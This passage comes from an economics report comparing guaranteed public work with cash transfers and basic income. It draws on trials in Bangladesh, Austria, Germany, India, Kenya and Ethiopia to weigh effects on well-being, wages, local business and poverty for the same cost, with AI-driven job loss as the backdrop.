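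Of Jahoda's five benefits, the results best support recognition, at least within the family. The evidence for the others is weaker. Giving workers a calendar of all their working days, instead of telling them their schedule week by week, made no difference. Workers had about half a conversation more per day than cash recipients, but the difference could be due to chance, and the extra conversations came on their days off. People who had been especially idle beforehand gained no more than anyone else. Still, workers' well-being fell by about 0.1 SD with each extra day since their last shift, so doing the work seems to have mattered, not just having a job.

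This is good evidence that J − C can be large, but a poor guide to its size elsewhere. The refugees had almost no other work, so they gave up very little by taking the job. The task was also light and the employer considerate. An Indian labourer who leaves her own field to dig a canal in the heat gives up more and does less pleasant work. The refugees' job may also have earned more respect than one open to everybody, since only five of roughly 200 adults in each block took part.

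The study probably made cash look better by officially paying the cash recipients their 450 taka for answering surveys, which the researchers intended to limit any shame about taking a handout. But eight weeks is a short time to change one's life with extra money.

### A guaranteed job in Austria and a basic income in Germany

Marienthal is now part of the municipality of Gramatneusiedl, where the public employment service ran a job guarantee from 2020 to 2024. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) evaluates the program. Kasy also helped to run the German basic income trial. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) covers how the trial's recipients felt, and *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) covers how much they worked.

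| | Austrian job guarantee | German basic income |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 people out of work for at least nine months | 107 people aged 21 to 40, living alone on below-average incomes |
| Comparison group | Half the participants, who started four months later; also unemployed people in similar towns | 1,580 people who did not get the payments |
| Support | A job at the agreed minimum wage, about €1,500 a month, for up to three years | €1,200 a month for three years |
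| Depression and stress | No clear effect on depression or anxiety | Mental health improved by 0.31 SD |
| Employment | 771 days in work over three and a half years, against 216 in similar towns | No measurable change; about 1.3 fewer hours a week |
| Cost per person per month | €242 more than ordinary support for the unemployed | €1,200 from a charity, and about €90 in lost public revenue |

The Austrian participants first had about eight weeks of training and counselling. They then got help to find a subsidised job with a private employer, or joined a new social enterprise that did gardening, carpentry, renovation and childcare. Staff adapted the jobs to each person, so people with other obligations could work part-time and people in poor health could do lighter tasks. Participants could also propose their own projects, such as a furniture restoration workshop. They could refuse a job without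 losing their benefits, but nobody refused an offer.

Kasy and Lehner matched the 62 people in similar pairs and randomly chose which member of each pair would start first. In February 2021, when only the first group had started work, they asked both groups about Jahoda's five benefits and money worries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first group scored 0.68 and the second 0.57. Activity and social recognition improved most clearly. The gains in time structure, social contact and shared purpose were smaller and could have been due to chance. The later Economics for Inclusive Prosperity brief describes large improvements in all five, but this comparison doesn't support that, especially since only 43 people answered these questions.

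A year later, participants still scored 0.13 higher on this scale than long-term unemployed people in similar towns. That comparison is weaker, because only about 30 per cent of the people approached in those towns responded.

The bigger problem is that the job also raised participants' average income from 888 to 1,280 euros a month, so the Austrian trial measured J − N, the combined effect of work and money. The money must account for much of the relief from financial worries. It is less likely to explain the gain in social recognition, but the trial cannot rule this out because nobody received the extra 390 euros without the job.

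Most of the additional employment was in subsidised jobs, but days in ordinary jobs also rose, from 169 to 198 per person. People in Gramatneusiedl who had been unemployed for less than nine months, and so did not yet qualify for a guaranteed job, found work faster than those in the comparison towns. The prospect of a guaranteed job does not appear to have stopped them from looking for work.

The scheme's net cost was low because Austria was already paying these people unemployment benefits. Spending on employment programmes was 731 euros a month higher per person than in the comparison towns, but spending on benefits was 489 euros lower, which leaves the 242 euros in the table. Up to the end of 2022, the net cost was 388 euros, almost the same as the 390 euros that participants gained in income. In the newer figures from the Economics for Inclusive Prosperity brief, which also account for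 taxes, the net cost is 220 euros and the income gain is 153. On those figures, the benefits of the work beyond its pay would have to be worth at least 67 euros a month to justify the cost.

India pays few unemployment benefits that a similar scheme could replace, so its government would have to bear nearly the whole cost.

### Purpose without a new job

The German recipients were not offered work, yet their life satisfaction rose by 0.43 SD. Their sense of purpose, which Jahoda's theory links to having a job, rose by 0.25 SD, although this result was weaker when the researchers did not adjust for initial differences between the groups. On a combined index of mental health and well-being, recipients scored 0.38 SD higher than the comparison group during the payments and 0.36 SD higher eighteen months after the last one.

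They also used the money in ways that might explain this. On average, they saved more than a third of it, gave 7 to 8 per cent to family, friends and charities, and spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends. They also felt more in control of their lives. By contrast, their extra satisfaction with their income faded as they got used to it.

These results count strongly against the idea that only a job can give people a sense of purpose. But 94 per cent of the recipients were already working for pay, and the trial excluded people on long-term unemployment benefits. Bernhard and colleagues ruled out a rise or fall in employment of more than 5 percentage points. The recipients therefore mostly kept whatever their jobs gave them, and Bohmann and colleagues think this probably contributed to their well-being. By contrast, a clerk whose job AI had eliminated would have the cash instead of a job.

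The German and Austrian results are weak evidence that cash does more for mental health than paid work does. The Austrian participants had been looking for work for an average of more than four of the previous ten years, and nearly a third had a recorded health condition, so cash might have done little for their depression either. The Austrian sample was also so small that the trial could have missed a moderate improvement.

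### Why the North American cash trials found less

The closest counterpart to the German trial is the American one that paid $1,000 a month. According to Bohmann and colleagues, its results rule out an average improvement in mental health of more than 0.028 standard deviations, which is less than a tenth of the German effect. Other trials in the United States and Canada also found no lasting improvement. One of them, reported in *How effective is more money?* by Jaroszewicz, Hauser and colleagues, gave some people a single payment of $2,000, about two months' income, and surveyed them up to fifteen weeks later.

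Bohmann and colleagues suggest that sharing the money within households explains part of the difference. The American households had three members on average, so $1,000 came to about $333 each, while the Germans lived alone and controlled all of their 1,200 euros. A single mother may have to spend the money on her children's needs before she can change anything about her own life. In Uganda, cash given to adolescent girls did not improve their mental health when they had to spend it on essentials for their families.

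Public services may matter too, because Germans have health insurance and a fairly generous safety net, so they could spend more of the transfer on things they wanted. In the American trial, only 58 per cent of participants had jobs at the start, and the payments reduced labour market participation by 3.9 percentage points. If people who left work also lost its latent benefits, that could have cancelled out some of the good the money did.

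These explanations are all plausible, but researchers proposed them after seeing the results, and the two trials differ in all these ways at once. The explanation about leaving work is especially uncertain, because someone who uses the money to quit a miserable job might well feel better.

In one respect, the American trial may be the better guide for developing economies, where most poor households would share the money. But trials in low- and middle-income countries have found that cash does help. A review cited by Bohmann and colleagues found an average improvement of 0.07 SD in mental health and 0.13 SD in life satisfaction. The effect of 0.06 points in the Rohingya camps is similar, so the experiment there does not seem to have favoured work by comparing it with unusually ineffective cash. Larger payments might help more, but a poor country could not easily afford payments close to the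 size of the German ones.

### Digging ditches in rural India

Researchers and officials in Bangladesh and Austria tried to create decent jobs, whereas India's NREGA offered unskilled manual labour. Ravallion doubts that such labour has much value apart from its pay. He writes that a job that is clearly useful and earns respect may be worth having for its own sake, but that most poor people in rural India probably see manual work as a way to get money. He suggests that a "right to leisure" might make more sense for them than a right to work. He also criticises the belief that hard work makes poor people better, regardless of what it produces.

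Making the work more dignified would also weaken self-targeting. If a village council offered pleasant clerical jobs at the same wage, better-off people such as shopkeepers' sons would apply too, and the council would have to choose among the applicants or pay for many more jobs.

Ravallion offers no survey of workers to support his view, and he accepts that some may find the work satisfying. Hussam and colleagues cite more positive evidence from an international survey. Among employed Indians with no more than a basic education, 59 per cent thought their work helped society, and 72 per cent described their relationship with their employer positively. But these people had all kinds of jobs, and 43 per cent seldom or never did hard physical labour, so they may have had little in common with people digging ponds for NREGA.

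Women's enthusiasm for NREGA is another reason for doubt. They made up more than half of its beneficiaries, even though most of the work was heavy. A worksite is one of the few places where a village woman can earn her own wage, in the company of other women and often close to home. The law also required sites to provide drinking water and a crèche. These features could make the work more valuable to her than the same sum paid into a household account.

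But many women may have taken NREGA work because they had no other way to earn money. The Rohingya women ranked themselves higher in their families with cash alone, so an Indian woman might gain much of the same standing from a transfer in her own name. High attendance at NREGA worksites does not show whether women valued the work itself, because they could not get the wage without working.

The Bangladesh method could settle whether paid work gives people something that cash does not. Researchers could offer women who had worked on a site for several weeks the same daily wage for staying at home, and count how many still came to work. They could also adjust the payment for staying at home until half the women chose to work. If half chose a Rs 300 workday over Rs 250 for staying at home, the typical woman would need Rs 50 to make up for the effort and time of working. If half still came when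 staying at home paid Rs 350, the work would be worth Rs 50 to her beyond its wage. Economists also need this figure to calculate the true cost of public works.

Other experiments in poor countries have not separated the effect of work from that of pay. Hussam and colleagues mention research on public works in Côte d'Ivoire as part of a growing literature that finds psychological benefits from employment, but these studies have the same limitation.

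### Which jobs, and for whom

Work seems most likely to offer benefits beyond pay when people have been without it for a long time and have little hope of another job. Both the refugees and the Austrians were in this position, though they otherwise had little in common. Work may also help men more than women in places where families expect men to earn the money, but this difference could shrink if so many men were out of work that families stopped judging them by their wages.

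By contrast, someone who lost a job to AI last month, such as a bank clerk, may still have former colleagues to meet, applications to write and good reason to expect an offer. The three trials therefore give little reason to prefer work to cash for such people unless they go months without being hired.

The kind of work also matters. The evidence is strongest for jobs that are part-time or adapted to the person, not too strenuous, and useful in a way the worker can see. A job as a teaching assistant or clinic receptionist could meet these conditions for a former bank clerk, but clearing drains outside her old bank might lower people's respect for her overall. None of the three trials tested what happens when people take guaranteed work far below their previous occupation, which is what NREGA's successor would offer many office workers.

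The trials also support offering work more than requiring it. The Austrians took their jobs without any threat to their benefits, and most of the Rohingya workers were willing to continue without pay. People who have tried a decent job seem to recognise what they get from it, so a government has little need to make them work for their own good. But giving them cash and leaving them to find something to do may not be enough. Hussam and colleagues point out that the refugees could have organised a similar activity themselves at any time but had not. They seem to have valued working for somebody who needed the results, which a cash transfer does not provide.

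## What each policy does to wages, jobs and local business

A public works programme may raise the wages of farm labourers who never take part in it, because landowners have to compete with the village council for workers. Economists call effects on people outside a programme spillover effects. Cash transfers also have spillover effects. Recipients spend the money in local shops, and some give up wage work to open their own, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire.

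### How public hiring can raise private pay

Suppose a village has one large landowner and 20 labourers, each of whom would add Rs 400 a day to his income before wages. Ten of them would work for Rs 250. The other ten have plots of their own and would not work for him for less than Rs 350. The landowner has to pay everyone the same. His profit is Rs 1,500 a day with ten workers at Rs 250, but only Rs 1,000 with twenty at Rs 350, so he hires ten.

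The council now offers work to anyone at Rs 327, about the average wage under the 2025 Act. If the landowner matches this to keep his ten workers, his profit falls to Rs 730. He can still make Rs 1,000 by hiring all twenty at Rs 350, so he does that. Pay rises by 40 per cent and private employment doubles.

This can happen only because the landowner has monopsony power, meaning he faces so little competition for workers that he can set the wage. If several landowners were competing, they would already have bid pay up close to Rs 400 and hired everyone. The council could then attract people only by paying more than that, and every person it hired would leave a farm short of a worker.

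The effect on wages and private employment also depends on the season. In *Labor Rationing*, Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani (2021) offered month-long jobs outside the local labour market to 24 per cent of the workers in several Indian localities. In the busy months, local wages rose immediately and local employment fell. In the lean months neither changed, because people who had been unable to find work replaced those who left. More than a quarter of the labour on offer in those months went unused at the going wage. A council that hires people in a lean month may therefore take almost no workers from private employers, but it may not raise private wages either.

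### Early and late districts in India

India introduced NREGA in stages between 2006 and 2008. Imbert and Papp (2015), in *Labor Market Effects of Social Programs*, compared changes in wages and work in the districts that started early with changes in those still waiting. Private wages rose by about 5 per cent. For each extra day people spent on public works, they spent about one day less on private work, which here includes work on the family farm and in the home.

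The timing and location of the wage gains suggest that NREGA caused them. They came mainly between January and June, when the worksites were open, and in the seven states that provided most of the work. But the government did not pick the early districts at random, so some of the gains could have other causes.

Zimmermann (2012) instead used a regression discontinuity design, which compares places just on either side of a cut-off for joining a programme. She found that private wages rose substantially for women but not for men, mainly in the busy farming season, and found little sign that private employment fell. Both studies found that the guarantee raised some people's pay, but their results differ on whose pay rose, when it rose, and how much private employment fell.

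Imbert and Papp's lean-season result is also in tension with the experiment by Breza and colleagues, in which hiring people in slack months left wages unchanged. One possible reason is that a month-long job gives a worker no bargaining power once it ends, whereas a guarantee lets her refuse a low offer this year and next.

Higher private pay is a large part of what poor people gain from public works. *Workfare or welfare?* (Imbert 2018), a summary of this research, reports that indirect benefits make up as much as half of the total gains for the rural poor. Better-off households lose because they hire labour more often than they sell it. Participants gain less than the public wage because they give up other earnings to take part.

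### Migrants who stay at home

Many Indian villagers spend the dry months working in cities. In a high-migration area where three states meet, fewer people migrated from Rajasthan, which provided more public work than the other two states. Those who stayed gave up much higher city earnings. Imbert concludes that migration has large drawbacks besides expense, such as harsh living conditions and time away from family. Comparing wages alone would therefore understate how much villagers value guaranteed work near home.

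The guarantee also affected pay in the cities. Imbert estimates that migration from the seven states that ran the scheme well fell by 22 per cent, and that wages rose faster in cities that relied on those migrants. The higher wages then attracted 5 per cent more migrants from elsewhere, which left urban wages only 0.5 per cent higher overall. Imbert's article for the Indian online magazine IDR puts the net rise at 1.4 per cent. An early version of the research, Imbert and Papp's *Short-term Migration and Rural Workfare Programs*, estimated an increase of 6 per cent for short-term manual work in cities. The published version, *Short-term Migration, Rural Public Works, and Urban Labor Markets* (Imbert and Papp, 2020), confirms that wages rose faster in cities likely to lose migrants, but the estimated size of the effect clearly depends on the method.

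Even a small effect like this would help people whom AI displaces indirectly. Laid-off office workers in Bengaluru might start driving rickshaws, which would lower drivers' earnings. Earnings would fall less if some of the villagers who would otherwise come to drive in the dry season stayed home. The effect would probably be larger if every state ran the guarantee well, because fewer migrants from other states would then replace them.

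### The experiment in Andhra Pradesh

The best evidence on wages comes from a reform of NREGA in the southern state of Andhra Pradesh, which reduced payment delays and leakage (programme money that does not reach the intended recipients). The reform reached different areas in a random order. *General equilibrium effects of (improving) public employment programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2023) compares areas that already had the reform with similar ones that did not. The experiment covered 157 sub-districts of about 60,000 people each. Sub-districts of this size contain whole local labour markets, so comparing them can capture changes in private pay that a comparison between neighbouring households would miss.

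The earnings of beneficiary households rose by 14 per cent. About 86 per cent of that increase came from outside the programme, because private wages and employment both rose. An evaluation that counted only worksite wages would therefore have missed most of the benefit. Muralidharan and colleagues reported in an earlier version of their paper that the state did not spend more on NREGA to achieve this.

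Muralidharan and colleagues attribute the rise in private employment mainly to employers' power over wages. In a competitive market, the scheme should have reduced private employment by drawing workers away from farms. People began to hold out for higher pay, and landowners earned less from their land. Employment also grew more in villages where fewer families owned most of the land. These results resemble the example of the village with one landowner, whose profit falls from Rs 1,500 to Rs 1,000 while his workforce doubles.

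Labourers' spending probably contributed too. The number of non-farm businesses grew quickly, and they hired more staff even though they had to pay them more. Labourers with more money would be good customers for these businesses.

Imbert and Papp studied what happened when NREGA arrived in a district and the government began hiring large numbers of people, while the Andhra Pradesh experiment tested a reform that made an existing guarantee more reliable at no extra cost. The reform therefore gave workers a better alternative to private work without necessarily drawing many more of them away from it. Employers had to respond to the possibility that their workers would leave, whether or not they did. A government starting a large new programme should probably expect more crowding out of private employment than Andhra Pradesh saw, and one fixing a badly run programme might expect less than Imbert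 and Papp found.

### Public works in Addis Ababa

Both Indian studies are about villages, whereas Ethiopia's Urban Productive Safety Net Program offered poor people in the capital work on local public projects. The government introduced the program in randomly chosen neighbourhoods first. Abebe, Franklin and colleagues (2021), in *Urban Public Works in Spatial Equilibrium*, found that participants did more public work and less private work. The projects also improved local amenities for everyone in the neighbourhood.

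Wages are harder to study in a city, because people commute. If public works leave a café short of staff, its owner may raise pay and attract a worker from the next neighbourhood, and that worker's old employer then has to pay more too. A simple comparison of the two neighbourhoods would show little difference in wages, even if they had risen in both. The researchers therefore used commuting data to model the programme's effect on labour markets across the whole city. A study of an urban guarantee in India would need to do the same, because comparing wards with and without a pilot could easily make its effect on pay look too small.

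### The basic income experiment in Kenya

*Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) studies the largest experiment on basic income, which is under way in 295 villages in two of Kenya's poorer counties. The charity GiveDirectly, which sends cash to people's phones, paid about 23,000 adults in 195 of the villages. Two of the researchers are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly.

In 44 villages, every adult was to get $0.75 a day for 12 years, paid monthly. In 80 villages, adults got the same monthly payments for only two years. In another 71, they got about $500 at the start, in two instalments. The remaining 100 villages received nothing. Household surveys began in late 2019, when adults in all three paid groups had received roughly the same amount, so any differences between these groups come from how the money was paid and what people expected to receive later.

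The table compares each group with the unpaid villages. A dagger marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| | 12-year income | 2-year income | Lump sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of businesses, including farms | +14% | +5%† | +20% |
| Their net revenue | +52% | +27% | +65% |
| Hours of wage work | −10% | −7%† | −3%† |
| Hours of non-farm self-employment | +18% | +17% | +16%† |
| Total working hours | +2%† | +4%† | +3%† |
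| Farm wages | +19% | +17% | +9%† |
| Construction wages | +40% | +22% | +31% |

People did not work less overall. In the villages with a 12-year income, they worked fewer hours on other people's farms and more in their own businesses. Most of the new businesses were shops. Villages with a 12-year income had nearly 22 non-farm businesses on average, compared with about 16 in villages that received no payments.

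The lump sum and the 12-year income did more for business than the two-year income. Banerjee and colleagues suggest this is because a shop costs a lot to set up. A lump sum covers this at once, whereas a two-year income may run out just as the shop opens. The 12-year income would make saving more worthwhile because payments continue for ten years after the two-year income ends. People in villages with the 12-year income did put far more money into savings clubs, where members contribute regularly and take turns collecting the whole pot.

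Kasy and Lehner argued that cash would strengthen workers' outside option, but the effect seems to have been small. Banerjee and colleagues asked people the lowest pay they would accept for a day on a public works project, and in the villages with a 12-year income this rose by only about 3 per cent. They infer that wages rose mainly because employers, who seem to have gained customers from the cash, wanted more labour, and only partly because workers had become choosier.

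The wage figures are rough. Village elders reported what people paid labourers hired from outside, and only about 60 per cent of villages hired enough outsiders to have a usual rate. Newcomers may also have held wages down. The lump-sum villages gained 13 per cent more households than villages that received no payments, apparently because people moved to where business was good.

When researchers contacted households again during the pandemic in 2020, recipients had lost the extra income from their new non-farm businesses. People who leave wage work to run a shop no longer have a boss, but they take on the risk of losing customers.

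Kenya's results on working hours fit those from most other places. The German trial found no measurable change in employment. Knight (2026), in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*, cites a review of 115 studies of 72 unconditional cash programmes in low- and middle-income countries, which found that recipients worked and earned more on average. Mexico is an exception. *The unintended effects of universalizing social pensions* (2026) reports that poorer old people became less likely to work when the government made its pension universal. Averages across programmes can hide such differences, because a poor 70-year-old might reasonably retire on a new pension while a 30-year-old might use the same money to buy a sewing machine.

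### How far a dollar travels

Some of the money that recipients spend becomes income for their neighbours. Dennis Egger and colleagues measured this in an earlier GiveDirectly experiment in Siaya, one of the same two Kenyan counties. The experiment covered 653 villages, and a larger share of them received lump sums in some areas than in others, so the researchers could also track what happened in nearby villages that got nothing. Each dollar led to about $2.50 of local economic activity over the following 30 months, according to Knight (2026), in *The World's Largest Unconditional Cash Transfer Is Building an Economy*.

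In the simplest model, people spend a share s of each extra dollar on what others nearby produce or sell, those people spend the same share of what they receive, and so on. The total is

1 + s + s² + … = 1 / (1 − s)

A total of $2.50 implies that s is 0.6, meaning 60 cents of each dollar stays in the area at every step. If shops spent more of their takings on goods from outside the area and s fell to 0.4, the total would be $1.67.

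Egger and colleagues estimated that the transfers in Siaya, which were equal to 15 per cent of the local economy, raised consumer prices by only 0.1 per cent. Shopkeepers and craftsmen presumably had time to spare and could serve more customers without charging more. The 12-year experiment also found no clear change in prices, although its price estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

The money in Siaya, though, came from abroad. If India taxed people in Bengaluru to pay people in Bihar, shops in Bihar would gain customers and shops in Bengaluru would lose some. The country would still gain overall if poor villages had more idle labour, or if the taxpayers would otherwise have saved the money. But a government that paid for transfers with taxes could not count on $2.50 for every dollar it spent.

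Wages from public works circulate in the same way, as the growth of small businesses in Andhra Pradesh suggests. In principle, a rupee spent in a local shop has the same effect whether the customer earned it on a works project or received it as a transfer. For the same budget, cash transfers bring more money to local shops only if a large share of the works budget goes to supervisors and materials and is spent outside the village.

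GiveDirectly is now trying this on a larger scale in Malawi, where it is paying about $700 each to as many as 230,000 adults. Knight reports that residents of one village have used the money to open a food stall, a guest house and a small cinema, and that one household sells chilled water from the area's first refrigerator. These anecdotes are encouraging, but they come from the first few months, when people have the most reason to spend.

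### What remains after the programme ends

Temporary public works seldom lead to lasting jobs. Only two of five studies that followed participants for some time afterwards found higher employment among them, according to J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials. Five years after an infrastructure programme in Tunisia, former participants were five percentage points less likely than others to be earning anything. The researchers suspected that some had come to expect higher wages and turned down later offers, or had missed good private jobs while on the programme, but they had no direct evidence.

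The Tunisian result is a warning about generous public jobs in particular. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind review of research on people without ordinary jobs, describes a similar pattern in the Gulf states, where governments have long employed most working citizens on good pay. Those jobs can support high well-being, but they also raise the wage people expect from private employers.

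In a trial in Côte d'Ivoire, cited in the World Bank review *Do Public Works Programs Have Sustained Impacts?*, Marianne Bertrand and colleagues randomly offered young people in cities about seven months of public work at the minimum wage. Participants earned more during the program, mainly because they moved from informal activities into a wage job. More than a year after it ended, they had larger savings but were hardly more likely to be employed. A few months of public work such as road maintenance will not restore the jobs that young people hoped to get before AI removed them.

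Short follow-ups can miss benefits that take decades to appear. The Civilian Conservation Corps, a New Deal programme, employed about three million poor young American men between 1933 and 1942 to plant trees, build parks and repair eroded land. *The Lifetime Impacts of the New Deal's Youth Employment Program* (Aizer, Early and colleagues, 2024) linked the records of roughly 25,000 of them to census, social security and death records. Serving for longer did not improve the men's chances of a job or their pay in the years that followed, but over their whole lives a year in the Corps raised earnings by 5.2 per cent and added about a year of life.

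Aizer and colleagues compared men who stayed longer with men who left sooner, and those who stayed might already have been healthier or more determined. They checked for this in several ways, including with data from a randomised trial of a modern programme modelled on the Corps, and their estimates barely changed. It is less clear that the work itself caused the gains. The Corps also provided food, housing, clothing, transport, medical care and classes, which together cost more than the men's $30 monthly wage. Men who had served longer were taller and healthier, and more of them moved to richer areas. An Indian worksite offers a wage, drinking water and a crèche, so it would be unwise to expect the same gains from 125 days of manual work there.

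The effects of cash also change over time. GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026) reports on young people in Uganda who received a one-off grant of about $375 each. They earned more than non-recipients for four years, but by the ninth year the non-recipients had caught up. After twelve years, during the pandemic, men who had received the grant were earning 22 per cent more than men who had not, apparently because they had kept more of their work. The charity has an interest in favourable findings, though it reports the fading as well as the recovery.

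In Siaya, recipients were still spending about 12 per cent more than comparable households up to seven years later, according to early results that GiveDirectly has described but the researchers have not yet published. Ten-year results should follow by mid-2027. In the other Kenyan experiment, the 12-year payments continue until about 2030, so nobody yet knows whether they will do more than a lump sum that cost far less.

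### Where employers can use AI instead

All the wage evidence comes from places where employers needed people. In the village with one landowner, each labourer adds Rs 400 a day, so the landowner can afford to pay Rs 350 if he has to. If a machine could do the same work for Rs 300 a day, he would buy it as soon as the council offered his workers Rs 327. An employer will pay at most the lower of what a worker adds and what it would cost to replace her, and AI reduces the replacement cost for some jobs.

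A job guarantee should keep raising pay for farm hands, masons and cleaners, whom AI cannot yet replace cheaply, much as it did in Andhra Pradesh. Its effect on the pay of typists and call-centre agents should weaken as software gets cheaper, and a guaranteed wage high enough to attract them could speed up their replacement. A basic income could also give employers more reason to automate if it made agents hold out for better pay. The small change in the wages Kenyan villagers would accept suggests that cash would add little to this pressure.

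Public hiring should also have an advantage where AI has removed many jobs, because it would crowd out less private employment when clerks have no private work to give up. A town in this position might resemble the lean season in the experiment by Breza and colleagues. The government could hire a quarter of the workforce there without taking workers from private employers, and the people it did not hire would find work more easily. Private wages would probably not rise, though, so participants would get nearly all of the benefit.

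Self-employment is a less promising option. The Kenyans who left wage work had new capital and neighbours with money to spend. Breza and colleagues found that in lean months at least 24 per cent of self-employment among casual workers happens only because they cannot find jobs. Most office workers who lose a job to AI and start selling vegetables would be doing so for the same reason. Cash could help some of them start a better business, but a former bookkeeper who went freelance would be competing with the software that replaced her.

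Local spending should hold up best, at least for services that people provide in person. A tea seller benefits from a customer's basic income whether or not AI could do the customer's old job. But the payments would have to make up for the town's lost wages. Suppose a support centre paid 500 agents Rs 20,000 a month each, or Rs 1 crore in total. A basic income of Rs 1,000 a month would replace that only if it reached 10,000 people and started after the centre closed.

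## What each policy costs and how much poverty it removes

Paying every Indian Rs 1,000 a month would cost nearly 5 per cent of GDP. A job guarantee costs much less in total because it pays only people who turn up to work. But part of its budget goes on materials and supervision, and participants give up other earnings, so each rupee spent raises their incomes by less than a rupee spent on cash transfers would. Economists who have compared the two in India disagree about which removes more poverty for the same money.

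### What India would have to spend

The yearly cost of a job guarantee is

workers × days × daily wage ÷ share of spending that goes to wages

The division adds the cost of materials and supervision. If wages are 60 per cent of spending, a government has to spend Rs 100 to pay out Rs 60. In Bihar the share was 64 per cent in 2008-09 and 61 per cent a year later, according to Murgai, Ravallion and van de Walle (2013), in *Is Workfare Cost-Effective against Poverty in a Poor Labor-Surplus Economy?*

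The yearly cost of a cash transfer is

recipients × payment + delivery

The table applies both formulas to India, assuming a population of 1.45 billion and GDP of about Rs 2.5 lakh per person. The guarantee figures use the average wage under the 2025 Act, Rs 327 a day, and a wage share of 60 per cent. The cash figures assume that delivery adds 2 per cent to the cost.

| Policy | Who gets what | Rs trillion a year | Share of GDP |
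|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee, partly delivered | 51 million households, 50 days each | 1.4 | 0.4% |
| Guarantee, full days | 51 million households, 125 days each | 3.5 | 1.0% |
| Guarantee, no rationing | 91 million households, 125 days each | 6.2 | 1.7% |
| Inclusive growth dividend | Everyone, Rs 2,500 a year | 3.7 | 1.0% |
| Basic income | Everyone, Rs 1,000 a month | 17.7 | 4.9% |

Imbert notes that NREGA employed 51 million households in 2016. IGC's *Do workfare programmes reduce educational attainment?* reports that the scheme cost about Rs 40,000 crore (Rs 400 billion) in 2009-10 and reached about 53 million households. That is about Rs 7,500 per household, enough for 50 days of work at Rs 90 a day if 60 per cent went on wages. The 50-day figure is a rough guess based on this older spending.

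The figure of 91 million households allows for those whom officials turn away. National survey data for 2009-10, which Ravallion cites, show that 44 per cent of those who wanted NREGA work did not get it. If that were still true, the 51 million households that got work would be only 56 per cent of those that wanted it, which gives a total of about 91 million. Some of these households would not want all 125 days, so a guarantee at this wage would probably cost less than 1.7 per cent of GDP.

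Even at that price, the guarantee would cost about a third as much as the basic income. A family of four would get broadly similar sums from either, so the basic income costs more mostly because it also goes to hundreds of millions of people who would never apply for manual work under the guarantee.

### The Economic Survey's estimate

The best-known official estimate of the cost of a basic income in India is a decade old. The Economic Survey for 2016-17 put it at between 4 and 5 per cent of GDP.

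India's Economic Survey 2016-17 calculated the payment needed to leave only 0.45 per cent of people below the 2011-12 poverty line of Rs 893 a month. Someone at that point in the distribution needed another Rs 5,400 a year to reach the line, or Rs 7,620 in 2016-17 after adjusting for inflation. Assuming that the payment would reach 75 per cent of the population, the Survey put the cost at 4.9 per cent of GDP.

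The cost depends heavily on how much poverty a government wants to remove. *Is UBI the USP of this year's Economic Survey?*, from the Delhi economic research institute NCAER, reports that the Survey also considered smaller payments. These would have cost about 2.2 per cent of GDP, or 1.6 per cent without the richest quarter, and could have cut the poverty rate to 9 per cent. More than half the cost of the larger plan therefore came from trying to lift almost all of the remaining poor out of poverty with a payment that went to nearly everyone.

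Economic growth has since made the larger plan more affordable. If prices have risen by about half since 2016-17, an equivalent payment would now be about Rs 11,400 a year. Paying it to three-quarters of Indians would cost about 3.4 per cent of GDP.

The central government was already spending about 5 per cent of GDP on some 950 schemes, including food rations, fertiliser subsidies and NREGA. The Survey warned that India could not afford a basic income on top of all these. But cutting the schemes would hurt some of the people they help, and Ravallion cites a criticism that the Survey's poverty estimates did not properly allow for this.

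### Following Rs 100 to a poor household

Total cost is a weak guide to how much of the money helps poor people. The example below follows Rs 100 through each policy, using figures from Bihar in 2009. Murgai and colleagues set the poverty line there at median consumption, so about half the rural population counted as poor.

| | Public works | Equal cash for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Rs 100 | Rs 100 |
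| Materials and supervision | −38 | 0 |
| Leakage | −6 | −10 |
| Forgone earnings | −21 | 0 |
| Gain to all recipients | 35 | 90 |
| Share going to people who are not poor | −13 | −44 |
| Gain to poor households | 22 | 46 |

The Rs 6 of leakage under public works comes from workers earning about a tenth less than the official wage. Village heads usually said these workers had not done enough work, but nearly half of workers had not seen anyone measure their work. The Rs 10 under cash is an assumption and covers both delivery and leakage.

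Participants gave up earnings equal to a little over a third of their wages, which reduces their gain from Rs 56 to Rs 35. About 62 per cent of participants would have been poor without the scheme, so poor households gain about Rs 22. With cash, 51 per cent of recipients are poor, and poor households gain Rs 46. Self-targeting raises the share of participants who are poor, but not by enough to cover the cost of the work.

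This need not be true where fewer people are poor. If p is the share of the population that is poor and q is the share of participants who are poor, then public works do more for the poor when

35 × q > 90 × p

For public works to get as much money to the poor as cash transfers do, participants would have to be about 2.6 times as likely to be poor as the population as a whole. In Bihar they were only 1.2 times as likely. If more than 39 per cent of people are poor, public works with these costs cannot do better than cash even if every participant is poor. If only 15 per cent are poor, cash gets Rs 13.50 to them, and public works get more to them as long as at least 39 per cent of participants are poor.

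In *Inconsistent Policy Evaluation*, Alik-Lagrange and Ravallion (2015) similarly argue from theory that a work requirement is more likely to be worth its cost where poverty is less common and participants give up less income. Bihar had some of the worst poverty in India, which favoured cash transfers. A richer state with the same administrative costs might get a different result.

### What happened in Bihar

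Murgai and colleagues tested this by surveying about 3,000 households in 150 villages in Bihar, in the early summer of 2009 and again a year later. They chose Bihar because it had both severe poverty and high unemployment. If public works could be cost-effective anywhere purely as a way to reach the poor, they should have been cost-effective there.

The study measured forgone earnings by asking participants what work they would have done without the scheme, for how many days and at what wage. Researchers usually estimate this by comparing participants with similar people who did not take part. But participants know about work they turned down, such as a neighbour's offer of harvest work, which an economist can't see from their age and landholding.

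In the first survey, sampled households had worked 18,900 days under NREGA and given up 7,700 days of other work to do so. In the second, they had worked 20,400 days and given up 9,300. The earnings they gave up varied widely. The largest group would have earned almost nothing otherwise, another would have earned about half as much as on the scheme, and a small group nearly as much.

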